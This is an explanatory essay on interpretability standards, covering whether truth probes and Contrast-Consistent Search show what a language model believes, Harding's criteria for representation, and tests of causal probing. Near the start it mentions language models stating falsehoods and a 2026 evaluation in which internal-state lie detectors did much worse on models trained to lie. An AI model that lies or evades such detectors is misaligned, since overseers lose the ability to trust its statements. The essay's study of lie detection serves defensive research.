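# When Does a Language Model Represent or Believe Something? Standards for Interpretability Claims

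## What a probe measures, and why two truth probes failed

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers in the field often report that a language model "represents" some property of a text or "believes" a statement. Their usual evidence is that a small classifier can predict the property from the numbers inside the model. Since 2023, a handful of philosophers have argued that this evidence is too weak to support these claims, and have tried to specify what better evidence would be.

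The demand grew out of attempts to build a lie detector. Language models state falsehoods confidently, and asking a model whether it believes what it has just written only produces more text of the same kind. Measuring the model's internal states would avoid this problem. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023; revised version in *Philosophical Studies*, online 2024, in print 2025) examined two published methods for doing this on Meta's LLaMA 30b, and both failed a simple test. Newer models have long overtaken LLaMA 30b, but there is still no dependable lie detector. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 evaluation, found that every detector it tested that reads a model's internals did much worse once researchers had trained the model to lie.

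### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for a piece of text, usually taken at a single token. OPT-6.7b, another Meta model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

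Information in such a model travels only forward along the sentence. When the model processes "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can depend on the whole sentence. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the last word is a natural place to look for the result.

A probe is a separate classifier, much smaller than the model, that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations alone. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, stores the activations and trains the probe on them without changing the model. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true and false statements separate along that direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

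Suppose a probe sorts true sentences from false ones with 80 per cent accuracy on a topic absent from its training data. The facts could hardly have come from anywhere except the model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, pointed out that truth helps with predicting text, so we would expect the model to hold such facts. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a passage may go on to correct the mistake, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets. It is then easy to treat the probe's output as the model's belief. Azaria and Mitchell did so, writing that their test requires the probe "to extract the LLM's internal belief". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, also described searching for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", with the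 quotation marks in the original.

Training optimizes a probe to match its targets, so the probe can use any feature of the activations that correlates with them.

### The labelled probe and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on 6,084 sentences labelled true or false, in roughly equal numbers, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true sentences from reference tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For the scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known truths and their opposites, which two people then checked. They trained the probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. On OPT-6.7b, its average accuracy was 71 per cent at the best layer. Giving the same model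 a few worked examples and asking it whether each sentence was true produced an accuracy of about 54 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They read activations from the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers at the word before the full stop. They also added 10,000 sentences about capital cities from Azaria and Mitchell. For each topic and layer, they kept the best of ten probes. Accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from .69 to .97, and was .81 to .83 on scientific facts.

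They then negated some of the sentences, including sentences about companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would score about .50.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Last layer | Fourth-last | Eighth-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative only | .826 | .821 | .810 |
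| Negated facts | Other topics, affirmative only | .408 | .373 | .373 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company sentences | .526 | .568 | .601 |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative only | .722 | .766 | .742 |
| Negated company sentences | Other topics, affirmative only | .555 | .460 | .431 |
| Negated company sentences | All topics, plus negated facts | .567 | .629 | .596 |

A score of .37 is below the .50 expected by chance, which means the probe gets negated facts systematically wrong. A probe that ignored "not" would score about .18 on them, which is one minus its score on the affirmative facts. The actual scores lie between .18 and chance, so negation shifted the probe's output, but far too little. Levinstein and Herrmann do not name the feature the probe picked up, but it looks closer to whether the words belong together than to whether the sentence is true.

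The probes with wider training scored only .53 to .60 on the negated facts, even though they had trained on the original facts, correctly labelled, and on 550 labelled negations of company sentences. A probe that detected truth should have needed little further training to classify the negated facts. One can reply that 550 negations among some 16,000 affirmative sentences give a weak training signal. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that more negations in the training set would probably give better probes, and later researchers did build probes that handle negation. So the table is strong evidence that these particular probes don't detect truth, but much weaker evidence against probing in general.

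### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues wanted to do without labels, since people cannot label what they do not know. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on logic instead: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question they write a contrast pair, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They run both texts through the model and train a probe p on the activations. Training pushes down the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

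consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting .5 for everything, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which equals .25 for such a probe and approaches zero only if one output in each pair approaches 0. Neither loss depends on whether any sentence is true. The losses also don't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the experimenters use whichever reading gives the higher accuracy, which means a CCS probe's accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent.

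A probe could solve the task trivially by detecting only the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS scored 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed at 83.8. The model seemed to retain knowledge that its answers no longer reflected. On GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as LLaMA, CCS scored only about 62 per cent.

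Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes for LLaMA 30b on plain sentences paired with their negations, from the scientific facts and the company set. The probes reached a very low loss, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the fourth-last layer the reason is plain to see. The average output there was .990 for affirmative sentences and .012 for negated ones. A pair with exactly these outputs would incur

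consistency loss: (.990 + .012 − 1)² = .000004

confidence loss: .012² = .000144

which comes to about .00015, where a probe that always outputs .5 incurs .25. (The measured loss at that layer was .003, because individual pairs scatter around the averages.) By the standard that CCS sets, this probe is close to perfect. But only about half of the affirmative sentences are true, so a probe that tracked truth would average somewhere near .5 on them, and near .5 on the negated ones too. This probe gave almost every affirmative sentence a value near 1. It had learned to detect "not", and its accuracy was .568.

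Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. *Still no lie detector for language models*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, is more careful on this point than the first version. It explains that the probes that found the negation were small neural networks with a hidden layer. Linear probes, which Burns and colleagues had used, could not separate affirmative from negated sentences after the subtraction, because no linear boundary can fully separate two groups with the same average. The linear probes still failed to detect truth. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version that the two philosophers posted on a web forum, gives their accuracy as 53 to 56 per cent, with a loss of only .002 to .004. These probes had therefore found directions that satisfy the CCS loss but have nothing to do with truth, and nobody identified what those directions were. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised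 Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a more elaborate normalisation, attributes the problem to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left within the pairs once CCS has removed the largest one.

### Why better data would not settle it

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that someone may find a better normalisation or a richer training set. They doubt that either would be enough.

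When training a probe on labelled data, researchers can only use sentences whose truth is beyond dispute. This excludes "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" and "France is hexagonal". For the remaining sentences, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and many other properties, so a probe that detected any of these would score just as well. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by including, for instance, an obscure but well-attested fact, which separates "true" from "true and commonly believed". But such a fact doesn't separate "true" from "accepted by the scientific community", and nobody could label the sentences that separate truth from everything experts accept, which are the ones people want a truth probe for. Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because a probe can then score better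 by detecting common opinion instead of truth. For example, the scientific facts included the false claim that humans have five senses.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add that labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. For example, people can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may not represent the statement as either true or false, leaving nothing for a probe to detect.

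CCS escapes the labelling problem and runs into a different one. Any claim and its denial have probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the claim is about. Let P(x) stand for "x is commonly believed", or for any other property of a sentence x. Then "x is true and has P" is a claim like any other, and its denial is "x is false or lacks P", so

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

A probe could output the left-hand quantity for a sentence and the right-hand quantity for its negation, and its consistency loss would be zero. For example, "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" is true, but few people have any view about it. This probe would output a value near 0 for the sentence and near 1 for its negation. Both values are wrong, but the CCS loss is still near zero. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring more coherence, up to the full axioms of probability, would exclude some properties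 but still come nowhere near singling out truth.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proved a very general version of it for CCS. For any way of sorting the questions into two groups, let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has outputs that always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. Every yes-or-no feature of the questions therefore has a probe with zero CCS loss.

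The proof leaves open whether training would find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could express it, so the team ran experiments. They had Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, process film reviews, and searched its activations without labels for the difference between favourable and unfavourable ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and in a substantial share of runs CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added. In a less artificial version, the prompt said that "Alice thinks it is positive", or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, which means that the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but the search without labels had found a more prominent feature. Farquhar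 and colleagues caution that a probe that only registered whether "positive" or "negative" occurred twice would have produced the same Alice result.

The problem is not limited to CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested newer methods on data with a feature more prominent than truth. Given political statements and a prompt that asked about factual accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. None of the techniques was reliable across the tests.

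These arguments show that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough to establish that a probe measures truth, but they do not show that it measures something else. Plain truth may well be easier for a model to compute, and for a probe to pick up, than "true and easy to verify online". Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a prompt telling the model to think hard about a sentence might make truth stand out more. Whether truth stands out in a given model is an empirical question that a high score is not enough to answer.

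### Late layers and a single token

A more practical complaint is that Levinstein and Herrmann probed the wrong layers and too few tokens. All three of their layers come from the last seventh of the network, and they read one token per sentence. They chose late layers because they reasoned that a model would need to process grammar and meaning before it could assess truth. Readers of the forum version replied that late layers are used for choosing the next token. They advised training a probe at every layer, keeping the one that does best on held-out data, and averaging over all the tokens. One of them had found that layer 22 of 80 worked best in Llama-3.3-70B.

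The evidence mostly supports them about layers. Azaria and Mitchell had already got their best result on OPT-6.7b from layer 20 of 32, where the average was .71, compared with .64 at the last layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) selects layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses layer 33 in Llama-3.3-70B, averaging over tokens.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. Jang and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, fitted a linear probe, and then changed the question to whether the answer was incorrect. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Halfway up the network, the probe scored .786 on the ordinary question and .783 on the negated one. Nine tenths of the way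 up, it scored .813 and .632. Levinstein and Herrmann had taken their readings from roughly the region where negation lowered the score, so it is plausible that they would have found a better result in LLaMA's middle layers. The test doesn't demonstrate this, because Jang and colleagues used newer models and negated the question rather than the statement.

There is less agreement about reading a single token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) still reads the final one, because only at that point has the model processed the whole input. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that in "Boston is in the US." the signal should appear where the sentence becomes true or false, and that nothing guarantees it will reach the full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between the full stop and the word before it, though this tests only a very small change in position.

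So the complaint is a good reason not to infer from a score of .37 that LLaMA 30b contains no truth direction, but it doesn't weaken the arguments about labels and coherence. Researchers who look for the best layer judge it by accuracy on labelled sentences, and "true and commonly believed" fits those labels as well at layer 22 as at layer 56. The proof about CCS holds for any layer. Farquhar and colleagues took Chinchilla's activations from layer 30 of 80 and often got similar results at other layers.

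Probing a better layer would not show what the model does with the information either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, and he still buys shares according to his own. A probe is like the forecaster, because training adjusts the probe to make its outputs accurate and leaves the model unchanged. CCS outputs are also a poor guide to the model's confidence, because a probe that gives .6 and .4 to a pair can reduce its loss from .16 to .0001 by moving to .99 and .01, however uncertain the model may be. Before anyone calls a probe's outputs the model's beliefs, they need evidence that the model itself relies on what the probe has found.

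## When activations count as representing a property: Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes how to get evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. The account applies to any property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence has a plural subject, and could also apply to whether a sentence is true.

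Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a model a "representation". In that sense, a model trivially represents its input. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word for something that helps to explain behaviour. If the system had not represented the property, it would have done worse at its task. Harding argues that many explanations of language models need this stronger sense. Suppose GPT-3 reads that the doctor told the patient "she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but picks the doctor when the pronoun is "he". One might explain this by saying that the model represents doctors as male. Whether true or false, that explanation has content only if representing something takes more than having activations.

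To test such claims, Harding divides the model at some layer. The lower part turns a text into an activation, and the upper part turns the activation into an output. A task is a set of texts together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations for a task represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
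- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding takes these criteria from ideas that philosophers of cognitive science widely share, and calls them "building blocks" in a theory of representation. Rival theories would fill in the details differently, so Harding doesn't intend the criteria as necessary and sufficient conditions, but lets experimenters treat them roughly that way in practice. Harding adds a new test for each criterion, built from probes.

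### Information

Let Z be the property and h the activation. The entropy H(Z) measures our uncertainty about the property before we see the activation, and H(Z | h) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. A probe's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and its expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So

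I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

Suppose half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of .9 has a loss of .15 bits, so the activations carry at least .85 bits of information about number. If 95 per cent of the subjects are singular instead, H(Z) is only .29 bits. A probe that ignores the activations and always gives "singular" a probability of .95 will favor the correct label 95 per cent of the time, but its loss is also .29 bits, so the lower bound on the information is zero.

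A probe's poor performance doesn't show that the information is missing, since a better probe might find it. The criterion is easy to meet, because activations preserve most of what is in the input and a powerful enough probe can extract almost any property from them. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences met the criterion on affirmative ones.

### Use

Satisfying the information criterion alone establishes little. An uncle whose share tips are always wrong supplies the full bit of information about whether a price will rise or fall, just as an infallible uncle would, because his tips can be reversed. Levinstein and Herrmann use Harding's terms to say that the reversed forecasts satisfy the information criterion but violate the use criterion, because the uncle does not act on them.

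Harding's test for use is a counterfactual. If we reduced the information about the property in an activation and left everything else alone, would the output get worse? The difficulty is that a single activation is only informative relative to some way of decoding it, and nobody knows how the upper part of the model decodes it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the upper part. The resulting procedure, the ablate intervention, has four steps:

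1. Train successful probes for Z that are plausible stand-ins for how the upper part could read the property.
2. Find a change a that makes every one of these probes g less certain about the activation: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).
3. Check that the probes for every other property Y give almost the same output as before: D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
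4. Run the upper part on the changed activation. The model uses the information if the output gets worse "in an expected way".

A model continuing "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. An intervention moves the probes for grammatical number from 99/1 to 50/50, raising their entropy from .08 bits to 1 bit. If the model's output also moves to 50/50, that is evidence that the model was using the information about number. If the output instead becomes 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", it may be a worse answer, but it favours the singular as strongly as before. The intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense, and Harding would conclude that it failed the third step.

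The third step also guards against a less obvious error. An intervention on number might make the singular and plural verbs equally likely, as predicted, but do so by scrambling the model's information about which noun is the subject.

The requirement that the output get worse also gives the right result for the uncle. If we erased his forecasts and he bought at random, he would be wrong only half the time and his investments would improve, so the information in his forecasts contributes nothing to his success.

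### Misrepresentation

The second criterion, use, helps explain why a model succeeds, and the third is meant to explain why it fails. In Harding's example, researchers have trained BERT, an older Google model, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

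The correct intervention tests this explanation by changing the activation so that every plausible part-of-speech probe moves towards the true label, "noun", while the probes for other properties stay almost the same. The distance from the true label is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". If that probability rises from .2 to .9, the distance falls from 2.32 bits to .15 bits. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the explanation. If its output stays the same, this activation's information about "waltzes" probably didn't cause the error.

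A common shortcut is to copy in the activation from a similar sentence that the model handles well. Harding points out that this instead shows what the model would have done in the state that the other sentence produces. We can treat that as a correction only if we already know that the other activation represents its own sentence correctly.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that we don't need this criterion to diagnose representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves out error because a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. For example, someone who aligns an accurate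 map of Toronto backwards will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will work for a driver who stays on them.

These maps are a problem for Harding's test, which infers misrepresentation when correcting an activation improves the output. If the upper part of a model systematically inverted some piece of information, correcting the activation would make the output worse. Harding concedes that incorrect representations usually, but not always, harm performance. But the criterion requires only that error be possible, and the maps meet that requirement. To say that the second map is wrong about the side streets, we have to assume that it represents them. So Yetman gives a good reason not to require an actual error before calling something a representation, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement that error be possible.

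That possibility affects which property we say the activations represent. Suppose an activation marks the false statement "Humans have five senses" as true. It may be misrepresenting truth, or it may be correctly representing what people commonly believe. If we never allow for error, we can always redescribe the property to fit whatever the model does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the same choice for algorithms. When a network follows a simple algorithm on every input but one, we can say that it made a mistake on that input, or that it perfectly follows a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. To call it a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the simpler description, for example that simpler algorithms tend to predict better.

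Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. This is a serious limitation for truth probes, since people want to use them on statements unlike those in the tests. Harding accepts this limitation to avoid the dispute over whether a model trained on text can refer to the world.

### Which probes can stand in for the model

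The ablate and correct interventions both depend on a set of "plausible" probes. Harding leaves open exactly which probes belong in this set, but provisionally constrains it to linear probes for which no smaller probe of the same type does equally well.

The choice of probes affects the results. One established method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, removes the part of the activation that the probe uses, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer recover the property. A non-linear probe can still recover it. So whether the method has reduced the information available to the model depends on whether the model's later layers can extract the property non-linearly. If every possible probe were allowed, making them all less certain about number could mean destroying most of the sentence, because activations preserve so much of the input.

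Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that too much freedom in mapping variables to activations can also produce false positives. They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a map that locates each of the algorithm's variables in the activations, replaces a variable's value with its value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect one exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

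In one of their experiments, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time even in untrained language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the success must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

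So an intervention with the predicted effect is not enough to establish use, because a sufficiently powerful search may find one in a network that cannot do the task. Much of the evidence in a causal experiment comes from restricting the search, so Harding's two constraints matter more than their provisional status suggests. Sutter and colleagues think linear maps may be advisable when there is reason to believe the model encodes the property linearly, but they have no general rule for other cases. Linearity doesn't rule out the problem, since even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

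Geiger and colleagues reply that these maps do give researchers control over the network, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that such an implementation need not explain anything, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child uses a general procedure for comparing pairs to judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. The child should then be able to do the same with arrows. The map for the names task failed this kind of test, because its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tried it on names absent from its training data.

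This is the most promising answer to the question Harding left open, because it replaces a judgement about which probes are plausible with a test that probes can fail. The researcher still has to choose the right new cases. The non-linear maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an experimenter who tested only those sentences would have been misled.

### Changing one property at a time

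The third step of the ablate intervention requires every other property to stay almost unchanged. This is difficult because many properties share the same numbers in the activation. If there are more properties than numbers, some of the directions that linear probes read must overlap. Harding advises researchers to control for a finite list of properties that could plausibly explain the behaviour, to tolerate small disturbances, and to compare these with the disturbances caused by a random change of the same size.

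Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well existing methods do. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which it has to choose between "locks" and "lock", and intervened on the number of the subject ("boy"). They then used separately trained probes to check two things. Completeness is how closely the probe's output for the subject matches the intended result, and selectivity is how little the output changes for the noun next to the verb ("keys"). Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. At BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

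| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses it, linear | 1.00 | .72 | .83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it, non-linear | .89 | .40 | .55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses it, non-linear | .84 | .37 | .51 |
| PGD | Reverses it, non-linear | .73 | .39 | .51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes it, linear | .33 | .78 | .46 |
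| RLACE | Removes it, linear | .30 | .78 | .43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues checked only one other property, the reading for "keys", and even AlterRep, with a selectivity of .72, shifted it by 28 per cent of the largest possible amount.

The ablate intervention also works by reducing information, but it has a lower standard to meet than the removal methods that scored poorly. Completeness for a removal method means bringing the probe to 50/50, whereas Harding only requires the probes to become less certain, which a much smaller change can achieve. The drawback is that a small change's effect on the output may be hard to distinguish from its side effects.

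Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself is the problem. English has no version of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so an activation without number corresponds to no possible sentence, and probes may behave unpredictably on it. Reversing the number avoids this, since "boys" is an ordinary word. Reversal also gives a clearer test, because a model that has merely lost the information should fall to about 50 per cent accuracy, while a model that relies on the reversed information should choose the wrong verb nearly every time. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to almost zero. This is good evidence that BERT uses the property at the last layer, but that layer is only one step from the output, and Canby and colleagues do not themselves claim that BERT uses the property.

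Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, object to using probes to choose the intervention, because a probe's boundary may differ from the one the model uses. Their method instead changes the activation in whichever direction most increases the model's score for "are" relative to its score for "is". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, it was more reliable than earlier methods by the measures of Canby and colleagues. The method is good for controlling a model but is a poor test of use, because an intervention designed to make "are" more likely will tend to do so whether or not the model was relying on the subject's number.

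When two properties usually occur together, Harding recommends intervening on inputs that have one property but not the other. For truth and common belief, these would be popular misconceptions and little-known facts. If no intervention can change one property without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

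## When a representation counts as a belief: Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

A model could represent whether a statement is true, in Harding's sense, without obviously believing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for calling such a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Some critics would reject the project because they think a system that only predicts words has no beliefs.

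### Whether a next-word predictor could have beliefs

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a well-known version of this objection. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact and the second comes from a novel, but in both cases the model works out a likely continuation. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On this view, a model contains knowledge only the way an encyclopedia does. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had already argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model stitches words together "without any reference to meaning".

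Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. In some environments accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and in others a system does better by acting without learning anything first, so Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

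An experiment with the board game Othello supports them on one point. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or an image of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. According to Yetman, a version trained without a quarter of the game tree still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, so it is unlikely to have memorised its answers.

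*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens. The Othello model is a problem for this argument, because training just as narrow still produced activations that carry information about a board. A sceptic can answer that an Othello position is only a summary of the moves so far, whereas the facts about Burundi are not a summary of any text. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that they have not shown that a model's internal states are about the world.

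Shanahan's position is also milder than it first appears. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant that models are nothing but predictors, and says the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word fits a bare model badly, since a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It fits a chatbot somewhat better, and systems that see images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot better still. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word fits best where someone finds something out and then acts differently. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski object to the word "just". They argue that the reasons for saying a model predicts words, rather than that it just does linear algebra, also support a slightly higher-level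 description. So neither side needs to hold that belief is impossible for every system built on a language model.

### Why Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model

Economists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. One method is to pay people for their forecasts. A person who announces probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Under this rule, people can expect to earn the most by announcing their actual confidence. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident can expect 79 cents from announcing .7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1.

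Herrmann and Levinstein think that such methods fail for language models. A model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would want it. Writing in 2024, they also doubted that models had preferences, and held that models did no long-term planning and had few ways of affecting the world. But researchers can read and alter every activation, and can restart a model from the same state repeatedly. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and to use that mark to produce its output. The standards apply to a candidate representation together with its decoder, which is usually a probe. They are meant to ensure that the representation functions as a belief inside the model and that researchers can use it.

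### The four standards

*Accuracy* requires the decoded values to be mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer. This matters because, if it is worth attributing beliefs to a model, its true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. The CCS probe that had learned to detect the word "not" fails this standard because it was right only slightly more than half the time.

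Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to judge a model's beliefs by accuracy rather than reasonableness, for two reasons. It is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and success depends on beliefs being true, not merely reasonable. A philosopher might still prefer reasonableness, because developers control everything a model reads. If the developers trained it only on well-supported falsehoods, we would hardly blame it for accepting them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this position is tenable, and they say reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially prepared data.

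Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy to the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson applied to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We cannot begin to work out what the speaker means unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true. This assumption covers obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but not less obvious ones, such as monetary policy. The accuracy standard is likewise limited to questions with settled answers.

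*Coherence* requires the decoded values to be consistent with one another. The values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and rephrasing a statement should leave its value unchanged, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoder also has to work on combinations of statements. If it gives .9 to "Paris is in France" and .8 to "Proust was a French author", the laws of probability require it to give the statement that joins them with "and" a value between .7 and .8. The labelled probe from LLaMA 30b fails this standard because adding "not" changes its output far too little.

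Herrmann and Levinstein's standards include coherence partly because theories of rational belief generally require degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms. Coherence also matters in practice, because if two wordings of one claim received very different values, we could not say what the model believed. As with CCS, researchers can also test coherence without knowing which claims are true.

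*Uniformity* requires one decoding scheme to work across subjects. A probe that reads truth correctly for statements about numbers but not about cities fails this standard. A representation also fails if it uses the same direction for both subjects but reverses it for one of them. The standard is meant to let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein report "weak evidence" that current models fall short, because Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction for statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for their negations.

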